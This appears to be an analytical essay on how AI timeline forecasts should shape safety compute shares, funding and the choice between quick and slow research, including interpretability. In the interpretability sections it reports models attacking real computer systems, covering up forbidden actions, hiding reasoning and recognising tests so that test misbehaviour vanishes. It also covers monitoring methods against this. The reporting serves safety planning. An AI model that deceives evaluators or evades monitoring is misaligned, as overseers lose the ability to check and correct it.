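A regulator in the model may reduce customers' service over the 18 months by up to 11.5%, or about two months' worth, and may delay each level of capability by up to a year. If all the extra compute for safety is taken from customers at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2% and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

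Taking compute from capability research also slows AI progress. As in the racing model, this gives safety knowledge more time to grow but prolongs the exposure to danger. In the baseline, a unit of compute moved to safety removes 25% more danger if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But taking it from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when that research is finished.

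The loss from that second wait depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. The table shows the effect, in the model's units, of moving one more unit of compute share to safety.

| Source of the compute | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use 95% of all compute | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
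| Capability research, if customers can later use only 45% | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after capability research ends, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Above that threshold, the compute should come from customers, and below it, some should come from capability research too.

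The threshold rises when slowing capability research causes little delay. If that research already uses more than about 64% of compute, taking a little away barely delays progress, so the compute for extra safety work should come from research, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show spending close to this level. At least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, as did at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the newer figure that Anthropic should free compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

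Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would add months of danger but little useful knowledge. Customers should then pay even if they could never use the freed compute.

In the baseline, the timing of safety work matters more than its source. Suppose the laboratory gives safety 25.8% of its compute at first and returns to 5% once AI has made 30% of the model's total gain in capability, which takes about 12 of the 18 months. Customers lose as much service as under the constant 14.8% share, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 52% instead of 58%. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and customers lose less when they give up compute early because AI models are weaker and there are fewer chips. With more frequent changes in the safety share, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If that chance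 starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

The model has no calendar date, so the AI Futures Project and a forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 could both accept its advice but would disagree about when to start. Under the model, a laboratory that expects an automated coder in 2027 should be preparing to raise its safety share that year, while one that expects it in 2045 has no reason to do so yet.

Gan tests whether laboratories have reason to wait until they know which safety methods work. The 13 versions of the model differ in how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger AI, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator must choose constant shares before learning which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also improve capability, the regulator's choice leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher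 than the best choice made with full knowledge.

Committing early is only slightly worse than waiting because roughly the same shares are best in each of the ten versions, so the missing knowledge would barely change the decision. This result covers constant shares on a fixed list of options, and a more flexible plan could gain more from waiting. The risk can still be high even when committing early makes little difference. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is about 97% even with the best constant shares.

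The loss from not knowing rises to as much as 5.9 points when safety work also advances capability, because extra safety compute then causes less delay and a regulator who knew this would have bought more of it. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in its measurement, where it had to decide how to count work that serves both purposes. In this model, better records of that overlap would help a regulator more than learning whether safety research is weak.

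### Philanthropic and public budgets

Money from philanthropists and governments pays for salaries and grants as well as compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%. Funders also announce the amounts in different forms, as one-off calls for proposals, yearly budgets or pledges without a schedule.

In February 2025, Coefficient Giving asked for proposals in technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, a rate of about $96 million a year. In its later appeal for grantmakers, it assumes a far larger scale. Spending $10 billion a year would be about a hundred times the 2025 rate.

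In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed a much larger sum, $25 billion, to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers technical protection against the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. Resilience would receive $1.25 billion a year if it got half the money over ten years, but $100 million a year if it got a tenth over 25 years.

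The foundation compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet, an argument that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. On the same day, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone who took that date seriously would want most of the resilience money spent in the first two and a half years, but the commitment set no such deadline.

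The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and funds outside research. Its budget in 2025 was about £66 million a year. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, so the institute's core funding can't easily change when timeline forecasts shift by two years within a few months. But a steady budget lets the institute hire people for longer projects.

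### Founders' promises

The largest sum that might reach AI safety is the $112 billion in shares that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away. Dario Amodei mentioned the promise in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* while discussing how AI could concentrate wealth. Concern about concentrated wealth is a reason to give money away, but it doesn't commit the founders to fund safety or to give by any particular date.

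The yearly amount for safety could therefore vary enormously, as this table shows for a few invented cases.

| Part of the $112 billion that goes to safety | Given over 5 years | Given over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.2bn a year | $0.6bn a year |
| 50% | $11.2bn a year | $2.8bn a year |

If Anthropic's share price halved, every figure in the table would halve too. The price would probably fall most if customers stopped buying AI, so a safety group that hired staff expecting this money would be relying on Anthropic's revenue, as the company's lenders are.

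Employees have made their own pledges, and Anthropic gives them voting power in return. According to thezvi, it grants employees special shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, and these special shares carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. An employee who cares about how Anthropic is run therefore has a reason to pledge early, whenever they expect AGI. Much of the money won't be available until spring 2027. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive within months of that date, before a new safety group could use the money to hire many people.

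## Do short forecasts displace safety research that takes years?

A safety group with new money has to choose between research it can finish within months and research that takes years. Anthropic took on a shorter project in February 2026, aiming to get past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such flaws. It built an automated system to do this and met the goal on 6 October, less than eight months later, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

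Building a new field takes many years. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance when they met ten years ago. Hundreds of people now work in it, and governments compete for their advice. Developing basic theory, training doctoral students and fully explaining how an AI model works are similarly slow.

### Will the project be ready in time?

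Suppose a safety project is useful only if the team finishes it before the AI that requires it arrives. The project's expected value is then its value if finished in time, multiplied by the chance that the team finishes in time.

The table applies this rule to two invented forecasts. Under the early forecast, the dangerous AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, so the median date is about two years away. Under the late forecast, the yearly chance is 3% and the median is about 23 years away. The mixed forecast gives each a 50% chance of being right.

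| | Early forecast | Late forecast | Mixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a one-year project is ready in time | 70% | 97% | 84% |
| Chance that a six-year project is ready in time | 12% | 83% | 48% |
| Quick projects ready in time, if a team does six in a row | 2.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Quick projects that the six-year project must be worth | 17.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |

A team could do six one-year projects in the time the slow one takes, so the last row compares the slow project with all six. To be the better choice, the slow project has to be worth only slightly more than the six combined under the late forecast, but nearly three times as much under the early one.

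Combining the two forecasts gives a result much closer to that of the late forecast alone. If the slow project is ready in time, the late forecast was probably right, so the team should judge the project mainly by how much it would help if that forecast is right. Even a team that is 90% confident in the early forecast should choose the slow project if it is worth 13 quick ones.

The rule undervalues projects that produce something useful along the way. If the six-year project delivers a sixth of its value each year, the early forecast leaves it with 34% of its full value, not 12%. The rule also overvalues research that goes out of date. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years earlier, so a theory tied to today's AI could be ready in time but no longer apply.

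### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. Their most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a model completely, which would be extremely useful for safety. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how developers might monitor a model's internal activity for signs of deception as it works and weaken the parts responsible.

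Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the problems this programme ran into. In 2023 researchers found that combinations of artificial neurons seemed to stand for particular concepts, and used smaller AIs to map thousands of these combinations. In 2024 and 2025, teams were producing different maps of the same model. A combination that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to unrelated text. Lie detectors based on the maps generally worked no better than simpler ones.

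In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had, over the past year, moved away from mainly trying to understand models fully. It now concentrates on research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think.

Much of Lindsey's explanation concerns problems Anthropic already has. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to check its behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

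These needs don't depend on a forecast, because Anthropic has already needed better monitoring. A team that expected AGI in 2045 would still have had good reason to work on monitoring.

Lindsey writes that the original aim, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, has also proved harder than the team had hoped, but that translating internal activity into text is working well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it. The team doesn't yet trust these tools as a main line of defence.

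*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator, which uses two copies of the model. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

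A team might abandon long research because it expects advanced AI soon or because it doubts the research will succeed. Suppose full understanding would take six years, have a 50% chance of success and be worth 20 quick projects if achieved. Its expected value is then 10 quick projects, more than the 7.8 required under the mixed forecast. If the team adopts the early forecast, the requirement rises to 17.5 and the team should stop. If it keeps the mixed forecast but lowers the chance of success to 25%, the expected value falls to five quick projects, too few even under the late forecast.

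A team that stopped the research because it expected AGI soon should return to it if AI progress slows, while a team that stopped because the research was too difficult should wait for a technical advance. Lindsey's reasons fit difficulty and present needs better than a change in the expected date of AGI.

### Google DeepMind and Goodfire

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that they were disappointed by the field's progress, and their own, towards complete reverse engineering. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. They had expected detectors built from these parts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

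The team now looks for tasks that can quickly show whether a method works. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's group partly suppressed this awareness by adjusting the model's internal activity, using a pattern derived from a single pair of prompts. This raised the rate to about 8% and repaired the test without the group needing to understand the whole model.

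AGI forecasts influenced Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind but were not essential to their decision. The team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to favour work that would be useful in that time. They would still want frequent tests if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and that researchers easily fool themselves without feedback.

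One commenter objected that this kind of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, let alone limited themselves to plans that would produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce more breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it, and they recommend checking after about two weeks whether a line of research shows any promise.

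Their impression has some support. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These rough estimates predate Anthropic's announcement, but they suggest that slow research had not disappeared from the field by the end of 2025.

Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, still aims to understand neural networks fully. In October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that they are much easier to read than most of the field had believed. In a preliminary study of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* describes the work as important but overstated, and warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Some OpenAI staff called the work historic,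 while interpretability specialists were less enthusiastic.

Cammarata thinks interpretability might become tractable soon, so he disagrees with the other two teams mainly about how hard the problem is. Goodfire's choice therefore doesn't imply a late forecast. If he is right, full understanding could move from the six-year column of the earlier example towards the one-year column. That possibility is a reason for the field to keep some people on the problem even if most teams leave it.

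Quick safety work also doesn't have to take people from slow safety work. In the week of Lindsey's announcement, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the dozens it had already moved came mainly from teams that train and run its models, so in this case the quick work displaced capability research.

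### Ord's case for planning across many dates

Ord argues that people should hold "broad timelines" instead of choosing between an early date and a late one. Well-informed experts disagree, and many are unsure themselves. Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

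Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A government minister might pick whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt. Others might wait for the experts to agree, but he expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be possible. In terms of the investment models, waiting has little value here because the information will come too late to use.

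One of Ord's examples of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, which reduces the book's expected value by 20%. The book is still the better choice if its expected value before that reduction is more than 1.25 times that of the best quick alternative.

Under the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that Ord quotes, which has a median of 2030, the book keeps a little under half its value, so it would have to be somewhat more than twice as good as the alternative. An author who thinks it would be three times as good should write it under either forecast, although the two medians are eight years apart. Kokotajlo has since moved some of his dates earlier, which means the book would have to be even better to be worth writing.

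Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He bases this on the plausible point that a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He also gives the example of Giving What We Can, the charity he founded with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate more. More than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later, so most of its effect came long after the first few years.

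He concludes that the world as a whole does too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may put too little effort into work that takes five or more years. He is less sure of the second claim because nobody has a complete picture of what those people are working on.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

If advanced AI arrives soon, only the people working on safety now will have been able to prepare for it, so each of them may make more difference than one of the many people who could be working on the problem by 2040. Ord accepts this argument and thinks this effect sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing a slow project too late. Nanda and colleagues add that experiments on today's AI models are more likely to help if dangerous systems arrive soon, because today's models are better stand-ins for those systems than for ones that arrive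 decades later.

How much this should shift the balance depends on how quickly extra researchers become less useful as the field grows. Suppose 500 people work on safety today, 5,000 will by the late date, and the chance of early arrival is 20%. If every doubling of the workforce adds the same benefit, one more person does ten times as much good in the early case as in the late one. Preparing for the early case is then worth 2 units (20% of 10), compared with 0.8 (80% of 1) for the late case.

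Returns might diminish more slowly. If total benefit grows with the square root of the workforce, an extra person is only about 3.2 times as useful in the early case. With a 20% chance of that case, preparing for it is worth 0.63, which is less than preparing for the late case. Two people who agree on the 20% chance could still recommend opposite careers if they disagree about how quickly returns diminish.

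Someone also has to train the larger workforce. A person who spends the next few years training five researchers adds five contributions in the late case, worth 4 units under the first assumption, which is twice the value of direct work on the early case. The argument for focusing on the early case is therefore strongest for researchers who can contribute immediately, and weaker for those whose main talent is teaching or building organisations.

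It also assumes that people can still improve the outcome if AI comes early. Forethought doubted that large sums of money could do this, but experienced researchers can change projects within weeks.

### Are good projects good whatever the date?

Some people think the debate about dates matters much less than this. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that a strong intervention shouldn't depend on every change in the forecast. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. Her group would ask for that pause whether AI was due in five years or seven.

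The argument works for the content of that demand, but less well for the campaign. PauseAI US has to decide whether to focus on the politicians in power now or on those who might replace them. In the forecast Ord quotes, Kokotajlo gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance of arriving during the next.

Monitoring a model's internal activity passes the test more easily, because developers can use it on the models they have and improve it for later ones. A six-year training programme fails because, in the earlier example, its chance of being ready in time was 12% under one forecast and 83% under the other. Forecast dates matter much more when one alternative pays off years after the other than when both pay off at similar times.

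Elmore also describes people who gave up projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spent months looking for something faster and found something worse. Suppose a project achieves 1 unit in its first year, 2 in its second and 4 in its third, while a faster alternative takes three months to find and then yields 1.5 units a year. Switching is slightly better if AI arrives after one year (1.1 units against 1), but worse if it arrives after two (2.6 against 3) and much worse after three (4.1 against 7). Elmore doesn't say how many people have made this mistake, but someone who treats a median date as a deadline could easily make it.

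In RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues looked for preparations that governments should make despite uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. They recommend continued investment in innovation whatever policymakers believe about timelines, and permanent, independent organisations to test AI capabilities, since leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years. In their view, governments can respond to job losses as they appear, but should prepare emergency plans in advance in case AGI arrives early.

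The review suggests events that should make planners reconsider a late forecast, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Within five months in 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose to about a quarter. The two measures differ, so that threshold may be further away than it appears, but a government that checks only once a year could miss it.

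Sarma and colleagues say that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is a reason to prepare for advanced AI to arrive early. An emergency plan written for 2027 could still be useful in 2040 with revisions, but an institution that opens in 2032 would be too late if advanced AI arrives in 2027.

But even the recommendations that suit many scenarios take time. A testing organisation needs staff, money and access to AI models before anyone will rely on its results. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible forecasts, many of the investments they discuss would mature too late to be useful. They still defend these investments as part of a portfolio, because the shortest forecasts may be wrong.

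### Should slow research wait for better AI?

AI that speeds up research could shorten some six-year projects to one year. Nanda and colleagues write that AI agents can already do some interpretability investigations. A team might therefore be tempted to do quick projects now and leave the slow ones until it has better tools.

Suppose a six-year project consists of four years of experiments and two years of training people to use the results, and the team can do these in either order. Two years from now, AI will make the experiments ten times faster but won't shorten the training.

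| Plan | Total time | Ready in time, early forecast | Ready in time, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two years, then do everything | 4.4 years | 21% | 87% |
| Start now with the experiments | 4.2 years | 22% | 88% |
| Start now with the training | 2.4 years | 42% | 93% |

AI could soon do two years of the experiments in about ten weeks, so starting them now saves only about ten weeks. Starting the training now saves the full two years, because AI can't speed it up. Faster AI therefore weakens the case for starting slow experiments now, but strengthens it for work that AI can't speed up. Ajeya Cotra's advice to start inherently slow work early follows the same logic.

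Some projects can't begin with the training because nobody yet knows what to teach. Early experiments may also show which questions are worth giving to AI later. A team that waits for better tools before doing any experiments could waste those tools on the wrong problem.

The table also assumes that AI speeds up safety research without speeding up the development of dangerous AI. If a safeguard needs four years of research and dangerous AI needs only three, the safeguard will be a year late. If AI makes safety and capability research both five times faster, the safeguard will still be about ten weeks late. For the safeguard to be ready first in this example, safety research has to speed up over a third more than capability research.

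Developers could give safety research such an advantage by letting safety teams use a new model first. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to speed up work on its successors, according to *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026). For now, Anthropic has agreed only to try a two-week delay. If safety teams could use the new model during the delay and it made them ten times faster, they could do nearly five months of research at their previous pace in two weeks, or 20 to 30 months of it in 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of the organisation CivAI considers both the two-week delay and Amodei's proposed law too weak to prevent a sharp acceleration of AI development.
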